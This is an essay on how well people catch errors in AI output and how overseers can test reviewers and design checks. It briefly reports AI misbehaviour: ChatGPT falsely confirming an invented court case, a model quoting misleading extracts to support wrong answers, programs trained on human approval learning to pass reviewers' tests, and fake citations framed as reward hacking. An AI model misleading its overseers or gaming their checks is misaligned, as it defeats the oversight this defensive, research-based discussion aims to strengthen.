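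Researchers know more about how many errors AI-drafted medical notes contain than about how many of those errors clinicians catch. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes from 142 consultations, written by three commercial AI scribes, which turn a conversation between clinician and patient into a draft of the medical record. AI models flagged 13,678 possible errors. After these were filtered for importance, two other models tried to refute the rest, which left 618 errors. At least one of these appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

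Many errors concerned allergies and medicines. In some notes from telephone consultations, the scribe recorded the patient's history as findings from a physical examination. A clinician who took the call is well placed to catch that kind of error, because they know they did not examine the patient. About 23% of the errors were omissions, which *For the record*, a review of research on such tools, notes may be especially hard to spot.

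The companies offer reassurance that a clinician signs every note. If clinicians found and corrected the errors in half of the faulty notes, about one signed note in six would still contain an error. They might do much better. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. That result may not carry over to language models, because a misheard word often makes no sense in context, whereas a language model's description of an examination that never happened reads like any other.

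### Errors that reached courts and journals

Outside the laboratory, the best-known failures involve made-up citations. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

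An invented citation has plausible names, a date and a court, so only someone who knows the case law well is likely to sense a problem, but anyone with a legal database can check it in a minute. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that only checking shows whether an answer that looks sourced really is. The lawyer tried to check, but he asked the system that had produced the error, much as the people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment had to do.

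In February 2024, the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published an article with AI-generated figures, including a rat with enormous genitals and labels that weren't words. The publisher retracted it within days, after readers mocked it online. The publisher then disclosed that one reviewer had objected to the figures and asked for changes, which the authors hadn't made. The journal had published the article anyway, so readers couldn't tell from it that a reviewer had noticed the problem.

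Cases like these include only the errors people missed, so they can't be used to calculate how often people catch errors. Suppose 200 invented citations turn up in court filings. Lawyers might have started with 1,000 and caught 800, or 80%, or they might have started with 250 and caught 50, or 20%. The 200 also leave out any invented citations that the court and opposing lawyers haven't yet discovered, so the true catch rate could be lower. A growing number of cases could mean that lawyers are checking less, using AI more, or examining their opponents' citations more closely.

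### References, time and ways of checking

The table compares the studies that controlled what reviewers could consult and for how long. It includes Zhu and colleagues' experiment, in which people judged AI-written sentences about a photograph they had just seen. For the passages and programs, it shows how often reviewers caught errors before and after the model was trained on human approval.

| What people judged | What they could consult | Time for each | Catch rate |
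|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about a photograph | Their memory of the photograph | Seconds | About 88% |
| Programs | Tests they wrote and ran | 10 minutes | 70%, then 52% |
| Answers about a long passage | The passage | 3 minutes | 53–59%, then 30–35% |
| Answers on law, medicine and Lojban | The AI system that gave them | About 7 minutes | 37.5% |

People did best when they had a fresh reference and only one sentence to compare with it. The errors in those sentences were also easier to spot than a flaw in a legal argument, and people wrongly rejected about 20% of the accurate sentences. The first row is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often reviewers catch errors than to a forecast.

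A reference passage is of little use to reviewers who don't have time to read it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which would take an ordinary reader about 15 minutes, but the reviewers had only three. They would have had to skim or rely on the extracts the model quoted. Wen and colleagues found that the model sometimes selected passages that supported its wrong answer, which misled even people who were trying to check it.

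Running a program is a more direct check than reading it, and the programmers had the highest catch rate of anyone who reviewed a whole answer. But each test covers only a case the reviewer thought of. Once wrong programs could pass a few simple tests, reviewers could learn little from a pass.

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment had the internet, 20 minutes and, in some cases, a bonus for accuracy, but they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. They rated the options before seeing the model's answer but did all their research afterwards. The ten people who researched without seeing GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated to GPT-4's, comparing the two sets of answers would have flagged 73% of GPT-4's errors and 27% of its correct answers. Only about 11% of the answers on which both agreed would have been wrong,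 compared with 25% of GPT-4's answers overall. The real error rate among agreed answers would be higher, because a person with a search engine and a language model may well get the same questions wrong.

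## Finding out whose hunches are worth acting on

The catch rates in these experiments are averages, but an overseer has to decide whether to act on a particular reviewer's hunches. Some reviewers may have hunches worth acting on even when they can't explain them, while others may do little better than guess. Knowing how people develop reliable hunches in other kinds of work helps an overseer tell these reviewers apart.

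### Regular cues and clear feedback

In 2009, Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists known for opposite views of intuition, published a paper about where they agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often chose a good plan without comparing it with any other. Kahneman had studied how intuition goes wrong, and had seen his own fail when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how well each candidate would do, even after figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

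Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue reminds experts of something they have learned. This requires an environment with reliable cues and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in one newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified cues that hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults.

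Some environments have no such cues. If public information could predict a share price, the price would already reflect it, so a trader's hunch deserves less trust than a nurse's. In others, the feedback misleads. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease and seemed to prove him right.

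Skill in one task may not carry over to a related one. Auditors can be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Confidence does not show where a person's skill ends, because it often depends on how well the information fits together, regardless of its quality. This is a particular problem with fluent AI answers, because their false details usually fit the rest of the text.

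### Half-second mammograms

Radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* by showing experienced radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists then rated each image on a scale from certainly abnormal to certainly normal and tried to mark where the abnormality was.

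Their ratings separated abnormal mammograms from normal ones with a d′ of about 1, but they did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was. They even did slightly better than chance (d′ of 0.33 to 0.40) on small patches of tissue that contained no tumour, including patches from the patient's other breast. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) found that radiologists did better than untrained observers, which suggests that they learn to detect this signal through practice.

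This gut sense of error is real but weak. With a d′ of 1, a radiologist who flagged 10% of normal mammograms would catch about 39% of abnormal ones. About 0.3% of women screened have breast cancer, according to Evans and colleagues, so among 10,000 women, the radiologist would flag about 12 of the 30 with cancer and about 1,000 without it.

The impressions are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 specialists who each read more than 2,000 mammograms a year rated the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.6 is the usual minimum for research, only 13 specialists reached 0.6 between their own two sets of ratings. Agreement between different specialists was 0.31. One of two radiologists had originally missed each cancer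 in the set, so easier cases might produce steadier impressions.

Gandomkar and colleagues warn that the absence of a bad first impression doesn't reliably indicate a normal mammogram, so radiologists should keep looking. Their earlier work found that the people with the most accurate first impressions weren't necessarily the best at ordinary mammogram reading. An overseer who wants to rely on someone's hunches therefore has to test their accuracy separately from that person's skill at ordinary review.

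### Doctors who felt that something was wrong

Family doctors see many children with coughs and fevers, very few of whom are seriously ill. The University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored* describes a study in which Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues recorded whether doctors had an intuitive feeling that something was wrong with each of 3,890 children. After examining the children, the doctors judged that 3,369 weren't seriously ill, but six of those later went to hospital with a serious infection. According to *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*, acting on gut feeling could have caught two of the six, with 44 false alarms.

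That is a catch rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, so a gut feeling multiplied the odds of serious infection by about 25. It raised the chance from 0.18% to 4.3%, which could well justify a second look. The absence of a gut feeling only lowered the chance to 0.12%. With just six infections, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

Later studies were less favourable. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 children in England with coughs and chest infections. After the researchers adjusted for symptoms and other factors, gut feeling didn't predict which children would come back sicker. Gut feeling was partly based on those symptoms, so it may have added little to what the doctors had already written down. But doctors with a gut feeling also prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children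 to hospital, which may have kept some of those children from getting worse.

*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that clinicians' sense that a child was seriously ill had limited value in a hospital emergency department, especially when it came from junior doctors. Feeling reassured, however, did help predict that the child had no serious bacterial infection. A doctor may learn more from feeling reassured after looking for danger than from feeling no alarm, and the same might be true of reviewers.

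Gut feeling may be most useful as one item on a checklist. Van den Bruel describes a rule that flags any child with at least one of four features: a doctor's gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, or diarrhoea between the ages of 1 and 2.5 years. The rule caught 97% of serious infections and wrongly flagged 13% of other children. When a child has none of the features, the odds of serious infection fall to about a thirtieth of what they were before the check. In these studies, the absence of a hunch alone never lowered the odds nearly as much.

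### Unconscious lie detection

Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues proposed that people unconsciously detect lies through a response to threat, but that the mind keeps the result from awareness because confronting a liar can damage a person's reputation. If so, reviewers might also unconsciously detect false statements. Street and Vadillo (2017), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception after All?*, call the account controversial because earlier research suggests that people are poor at detecting lies.

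A related claim is that people judge lies better after thinking about something else for a while. Moi and Shanks (2015), in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, tested this in two experiments in which 226 people watched eight video recordings. Those who judged the recordings after a distraction did no better than those who judged them immediately or after deliberate thought.

Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, objects that studies favouring unconscious detection compare measures that aren't comparable and have questionable results in their control conditions. He concludes that disciplined thought generally catches more lies than intuition. Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, consider the results inconsistent and ask whether it is too soon to give up on unconscious detection.

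Another reason to doubt unconscious lie detection is that skilled intuition requires learning which cues matter, and people have little chance to do so because they seldom find out whether a stranger lied to them. Until studies reliably replicate unconscious detection, an overseer has no good reason to look for signs that a reviewer who approved an output unconsciously noticed an error.

### What reviewers get to learn

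Reviewers of AI output often lack feedback too. A reviewer who approves an answer that wrongly dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1879 may never hear about it again, just as they would hear nothing after approving a correct answer. If an editor rewrites every flagged sentence without checking whether it was wrong, even a needless flag seems to have led to a correction. As with the physician and typhoid, the reviewer's own action produces the apparent proof.

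The cues also change with the models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more often than its predecessor, Argon, when it lacks a fact, so a reviewer used to getting "I don't know" from Argon would trust Carbon too much. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, more wrong programs passed the reviewers' tests after the model's extra training, so trusting programs that passed a few tests would have become riskier while still seeming to work.

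A reviewer's doubt may come from knowing the subject, such as the history of the Suez Canal, or from knowing a particular model's habits, such as vague wording when it lacks a fact. Subject knowledge should remain useful when the model changes, because the facts stay the same, but knowledge of one model's habits may not. When a reviewer has a good record, the overseer should therefore find out which kind of doubt produced it.

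Even then, the reviewer may have good hunches about dates and poor ones about arguments. This would fit the auditors' uneven skill and the finding that people who sense one kind of reasoning error don't reliably sense another.

### Recognising AI authorship

People can become very good at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to judge whether a person or an AI system had written each of 300 nonfiction articles. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. These five had no special training or feedback, and the researchers had paraphrased some of the AI articles to disguise them.

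A majority vote makes individuals look better than they are. If five people were each right 93% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority would be right about 99.7% of the time, which matches the result. But 93% is still far better than reviewers did on whole answers in any of the error-detection experiments.

This is consistent with the need for feedback, because frequent users get plenty of practice outside the experiment. Whenever they ask a chatbot for text, they know who wrote the result. The cues are also regular: Russell and colleagues found that these readers relied heavily on particular words, though they noticed subtler features too.

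Those words appear in both right and wrong answers. If a publisher's queue contains 1,000 AI answers and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who could detect AI writing perfectly would flag all 1,000 without knowing which 100 had errors. The skill could still help the reviewer judge sources. If they check the canal's 1879 opening date against a web page and recognise the page as AI-written, they have reason to look for a better source, even if the dates match.

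### When errors become rare

As models improve, reviewers will see fewer errors to learn from. According to the University of Oxford's account, Van den Bruel makes the same point about doctors, who see fewer serious infections now that more children are immunised. People may also become worse at catching the remaining errors because they are rare.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching pictures for a target miss it much more often when it seldom appears. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone can raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40% or more. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications and finds a large shift in people's criterion towards saying that no target was there, but no reliable change in their sensitivity, meaning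 their ability to tell whether one was there. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners didn't reliably differ from novices.

A stricter criterion can be sensible when errors are rare, because a faint doubt is then more likely to be a false alarm. It causes trouble when missing an error does much more harm than making an unnecessary check. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation for why people miss rare targets. They had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and often asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. If that is also true of reviewers, telling them to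 flag weaker doubts won't help much, because a reviewer whose mind is wandering has no doubts to flag.

Suppose the model improves, so that only 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong instead of 100. Suppose also that the reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag, and their catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, even though they can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before. They would now miss 14 errors instead of 40. That is still better for the publisher's readers, but at the old catch rate the reviewer would have missed only eight.

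Researchers don't seem to have tested whether this happens when people review AI-written text, by changing only how often the text is wrong. Searching a picture for a known object differs from reading an answer that could be wrong in many ways, so the effect might be larger or smaller. One of the closest experiments, *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), gave a different result. In it, 226 people classified pictures of galaxies that an AI system had passed on as better left to a person. When most of the pictures belonged to one class, people made more mistakes on the common class, not the rare one. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers.

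Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem, because a majority vote will usually miss an error that most people miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

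### Testing with seeded errors

Airports already test baggage screeners, who search for rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners who spot one of these pictures learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

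An overseer can do something similar with AI answers. Somebody checks a set of answers, then puts a known mistake, or seeded error, into some of them and leaves the rest correct. The reviewer knows that the queue contains tests, but not which answers they are. The overseer keeps a list of the seeded errors so that none of them reaches a reader.

The errors should be kinds that would do harm in the actual work. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that review scientific papers, provides useful templates, including altered numbers, claims stronger than the results support, and reversed statements. The table adapts these to answers about the Suez Canal and adds a faulty argument and an omission.

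| Kind of error | Correct answer | Answer with seeded error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The canal opened in 1869. | The canal opened in 1879. |
| Overstated claim | Many ships avoided the canal in early 2024. | All ships avoided the canal in early 2024. |
| Reversed statement | The canal stayed open in early 2024. | The canal was shut in early 2024. |
| Faulty argument | Ships sailed round Africa to avoid attacks in the Red Sea. | Ships sailed round Africa, so the canal must have been shut. |
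| Omission | The history mentions the closure from 1967 to 1975. | The history leaves out the closure. |

Before looking anything up, the reviewer rates their doubt about each answer from 0 to 100, then checks the answer and gives a verdict. Without the early rating, the overseer couldn't tell whether the reviewer caught an error by hunch or by looking it up. The rating also shows when the reviewer felt doubt but approved the answer anyway. Showing the reviewer some of the same answers a month later would test whether their hunches are more stable than the radiologists' were.

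The overseer then chooses how much doubt counts as a flag and calculates the catch rate for each kind of error and the false-alarm rate on the correct answers. Afterwards, the reviewer learns which answers were wrong and why, which gives them some of the practice and feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks.

The overseer's feedback can change how readily people report errors. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every item, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Epping and colleagues instead gave feedback only on test items. In their field experiment, 290 people labelled images of blood cells, 20% of them cancerous, with test images mixed in. People missed fewer of the cancerous cells among the other images when half of the test images were cancerous than when 20% were, but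 they also raised more false alarms.

Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more of the Ts, without the extra false alarms, when the researchers added displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them. A clearly printed T is easy to recognize once seen, but a blood cell can look ambiguous. Doubtful sentences are probably more like the cells, so overseers should expect some extra false alarms.

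The benefit was also narrow. When students searched for both T and O but the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A reviewer whose tests contain only false dates may therefore get better at catching false dates but no better at catching bad arguments. Since the tests can make people more alert, a catch rate measured during testing may not last after the tests stop.

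The overseer should repeat the test when the publisher switches to a new model, using errors typical of that model.

### How much 40 errors can show

Suppose a reviewer reads 160 test answers, 40 with a seeded error and 120 without. Going only by a feeling of doubt, they flag 26 of the 40 wrong answers (a 65% catch rate) and 12 of the 120 correct ones (a 10% false-alarm rate). Their d′ is about 1.7.

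Another 40 errors would probably give a somewhat different catch rate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.65 and n = 40, it runs from about 50% to 78%. If 10% of the answers in the real queue are wrong, and the false-alarm rate is exactly 10%, then between 2.6% and 5.8% of the answers this reviewer doesn't flag will be wrong. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side of 65% would take roughly 350 seeded errors.

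With a small test, it is also easy to mistake a lucky reviewer for the best one. If ten reviewers all had a true catch rate of 65%, the highest score on a test of 40 errors would typically be about 77% and the lowest about 53%. The overseer should test the top scorer again on new errors before giving that person's hunches special weight.

If the whole test is run in one afternoon, a quarter of the answers will be wrong, far more than in ordinary work. If rare errors are harder to catch, the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches them in ordinary work. Spreading the seeded errors through the normal queue avoids this but takes longer. If they make up 2% of the queue, the reviewer has to read 2,000 answers to see 40 of them.

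### Seeded errors that are too easy

A person who inserts an error may leave clues that a real error wouldn't have. If they change an opening date from 1869 to 1879 but leave a sentence saying that digging began in 1859 and took ten years, the reviewer can catch the error by arithmetic. Several templates in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* leave this kind of clue, because the altered statement contradicts another part of the paper. But a model that gets the opening date wrong may write the rest of the answer to match.

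Catch rates can depend heavily on how subtle the errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems, not people, on errors inserted into scientific papers and graded from subtle to blatant. Almost every system caught more errors on average as they became more blatant. Three of the stronger systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones.

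The best test errors are ones the AI system made and somebody later found by checking sources. Even these are probably too easy on average, because nobody has found the hardest ones. The overseer can reduce the problem by having someone check a random sample of approved answers line by line and adding any errors they find to the test.

Grading the seeded errors by difficulty also helps predict a reviewer's catch rate in ordinary work. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors were blatant and 20 were subtle, and the reviewer caught 18 of the blatant ones (90%) and 8 of the subtle ones (40%), or 65% overall. If 80% of real errors are subtle, the expected catch rate in ordinary work is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. The estimate for subtle errors is also less certain, with an interval from about 22% to 61%, so the next test should include more of them.

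## Running a review that does not depend on hunches

Testing can estimate how many errors a reviewer will miss, but it doesn't catch those errors. Some of them don't conflict with anything the reviewer knows, so better hunches won't reveal them. An overseer can catch some of these by deciding in advance which answers people must check, how to check them, and what to do when someone has a doubt they can't explain.

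### Choosing what to check before anyone reads it

Suppose each answer about the Suez Canal contains 12 statements, and looking one up takes a minute. Checking 1,000 such answers would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, so most publishers wouldn't check them all. But if they check only the answers a reviewer doubts, they will miss the errors in answers that seemed right.

One way to choose what to check is by the stakes. A check is worth making only if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the effort it takes. Checking a date is probably worthwhile in a textbook going to print, but may not be in a draft that an editor will rewrite anyway.

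Some statements, such as court citations, deserve a check every time because checking is quick and an error does a lot of damage. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors such as invented citations.

The overseer should also check a random sample of the other answers, including ones that reviewers approved without hesitation. If 3% of approved answers were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, so finding none only suggests that the error rate is below about 3%. To be equally sure that the rate is below 1%, the overseer would need to find no errors in a sample of about 300.

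### Writing down an answer first

Reviewers can also write down their own answer, or what they expect to find, before they see the AI system's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before accepting a machine's suggestion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion on 199 people. Participants were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a healthier one. A simulated AI system suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

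When the AI system was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing groups and 49% without AI. But forcing didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, so it may have made people less accurate when the AI system was right. None of the three forms of forcing did reliably better than the others, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than simply waiting. People also tended to dislike the designs that best protected them from the AI system's mistakes.

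Later results are mixed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a system that recommended answers with one that helped people test hypotheses. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but with recommendations they needed less evidence before deciding, experts as much as novices. That supports hiding the AI system's answer at first. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients might become violent.

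In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. They had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to say how the result would differ if one step changed. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who imagined changes, but neither group differed reliably from people who were asked no questions. Participants thought imagining changes was more helpful, so an overseer shouldn't choose between such questions by asking reviewers which they prefer.

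People may abandon a good answer when a machine disagrees with it. Scientific American describes a simulation of drone warfare in which people classified images as civilians or enemy combatants and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their first judgements were mostly accurate, but people usually reversed them when the robot disagreed.

The overseer should therefore keep the reviewer's first answer and have someone check any point where it differs from the AI system's. If the reviewer wrote 1869 and the AI system wrote 1879, someone should look up the date, even if the reviewer now thinks the AI system is right.

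Before reading an AI's output, reviewers who don't know the answer can list what a good one should contain. For a history of shipping through a canal, they might list the periods when the canal was closed. A manager who writes "twelve monthly files" before opening a sales report has a reason to check that the report covers all twelve. Such a list is one of the few ways to catch an omission, though it works only if the reviewer thinks of the missing item.

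### Checking one claim at a time

After reading the answer, the reviewer can split it into separate claims and check each one against something outside the answer. This helps mainly because people are more likely to check when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong AI advice only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem alone. It also cites evidence that people got better at checking an AI system's data analysis when the system broke the work into smaller goals and assumptions they could edit.

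Sources help for the same reason. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanations contradicted themselves. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such experiments, adds that an explanation without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Such an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

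Reviewers can miss errors even with the source in view. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that they thought an AI system had extracted from company reports. The table from the report was on the same screen. People caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules about which figures to count, even though those rules were also on the screen.

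Comparing two numbers is easier than deciding whether a number is interpreted correctly in the answer. A reviewer therefore needs a different check for each kind of claim, and each check has its own weakness.

| Kind of claim | Example | Check | How an error could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The canal opened in 1879. | Look it up in a reliable source. | The source repeats the same error. |
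| Calculation | Digging began in 1859 and took ten years, so the canal opened in 1869. | Redo the sum. | The sum is right but the starting figures are wrong. |
| Definition | Traffic through the canal fell by half. | Find out whether "traffic" means ships or cargo. | The reviewer doesn't think of the second meaning. |
| Argument | Ships sailed round Africa, so the canal was shut. | Look for another reason to take the longer route. | The reviewer can't think of one. |
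| Completeness | This history covers every closure since 1945. | Compare it with an independent list. | The list leaves out the same closure. |

Checking 12 claims this way may take longer than the 12 minutes assumed above, because arguments and definitions take more than a minute each. Most reviewers have time to do this only for high-stakes answers, the random sample, and answers that somebody doubts.

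### Flags that need no explanation

Reviewers should be able to flag an answer with one click, without saying what is wrong. Many reviewers who sense an error can't name it, and the evidence suggests that asking them for extra work discourages them from reporting it.

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some participants only had to say that a figure was wrong, while others also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures, apparently because they applied a stricter criterion for flagging. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was much the same.

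An overseer who makes flagging easier should expect to catch more real errors but also get more false alarms. That is usually a good trade if each flagged answer is then checked, but it would be a bad one if each were simply rejected. In the earlier worked example, the reviewer flagged 150 answers, and rejecting them all would discard 90 correct answers to remove 60 wrong ones.

Reviewers should close a flag only after someone has checked the flagged passage. Rereading the AI system's explanation or asking the system whether it is sure doesn't count as a check, because a persuasive explanation can remove a doubt without correcting the error. If possible, someone other than the reviewer should do the checking, because reviewers may raise fewer flags if each one adds to their own work.

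If the check finds nothing, the answer can be accepted. Suppose that checks find 90% of the errors in flagged answers. They would miss six of the 60 wrong answers that the reviewer flagged, and the 90 correct answers flagged would also pass. About 6% of the answers that passed would then be wrong, only slightly more than the 4.7% error rate among answers the reviewer didn't flag. The overseer should also tell the reviewer the result of each check, because ordinary reviewing gives little feedback.

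### AI critics and opposing arguments

Another AI system can also look for errors. It doesn't get tired, and it may draw on knowledge the reviewer lacks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such criticism is by having 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 scientific papers. People wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI systems wrote the rest.

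On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About 26% of the issues the AI systems raised were ones that no human reviewer mentioned. But the AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers did, and they sometimes lost track of details in long papers or exaggerated minor problems. The study doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knew how many errors the papers contained.

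Pairs of AI systems raised the same issue 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Adding one AI critic to a human review may therefore help a lot, but adding a second may help much less.

Shared errors are a more serious problem than shared criticisms, because a critic may accept a false statement for the same reason that the author made it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by asking AI models which of two answers was better and comparing their mistakes. They estimated how many independent judges a panel was worth with the formula

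n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and ten judges count as ten. If the judges always make the same errors, ρ is 1 and ten judges count as one. In a test with ten judges built from five small models, ρ was 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges.

More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time, that correlation means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

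Choosing a critic from another company may therefore help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that this made little difference among leading models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different type of AI judge and found that it, too, tended to go wrong in the same places as language models. Smaller models shared few errors with leading ones in Hossain and colleagues' test, but they were right only about two-thirds of the time.

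An overseer can have two AI systems argue with each other instead of asking one critic for a verdict. This method, called AI debate, assumes that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one. But in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, reading arguments for both options had no reliable effect on how much people's answers improved.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a cooperative method in which two AI systems try to find the exact point on which they disagree and can change their positions. On difficult questions where the two systems had disagreed and one of them was right, a weaker AI model chose the correct answer 49.2% of the time after a debate, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from both systems, and 62.1% after the cooperative method.

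These judges were AI models, so people might do better or worse. Always taking the answer of whichever system was more accurate overall would have been right about 65% of the time, slightly more often than any method that used a judge. The cooperative method also risks missing errors that the two systems share. When they agreed on an answer, the judge accepted it in 605 of 607 cases, including those where both were wrong.

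An AI critic is most useful for suggesting what to check. The overseer might ask it to list the five claims most likely to be wrong, with a source that could settle each one, and have a person look them up. The reviewer should give a first verdict before seeing the list, and shouldn't assume a claim is right because the critic didn't list it.

### Proofs and tests that a computer can check

For some tasks, a computer can do the checking. A spreadsheet can recalculate a total, and a program can be run against a set of tests. The strongest check of this kind is formal verification, in which someone states exactly what a program must do and a proof checker confirms each step of a proof that the program does it. A sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof, however fluent or convincing a person would find it.

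Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. AI systems can now do much of the proof writing, which makes the method practical for more software.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so somebody still has to check that the specification is right. If the specification for a sorting program has the same gap as the incomplete assertion described earlier, a proof checker will correctly accept a program that deletes the whole list. The specification also has to require the result to contain the same numbers as the original list.

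Reviewers can easily overlook the limits of a proof. A proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error, but only if the program does one thing at a time and its inputs stay below a set size. A reviewer who reads only that the software has been "proved safe" might assume the proof covers much more than that.

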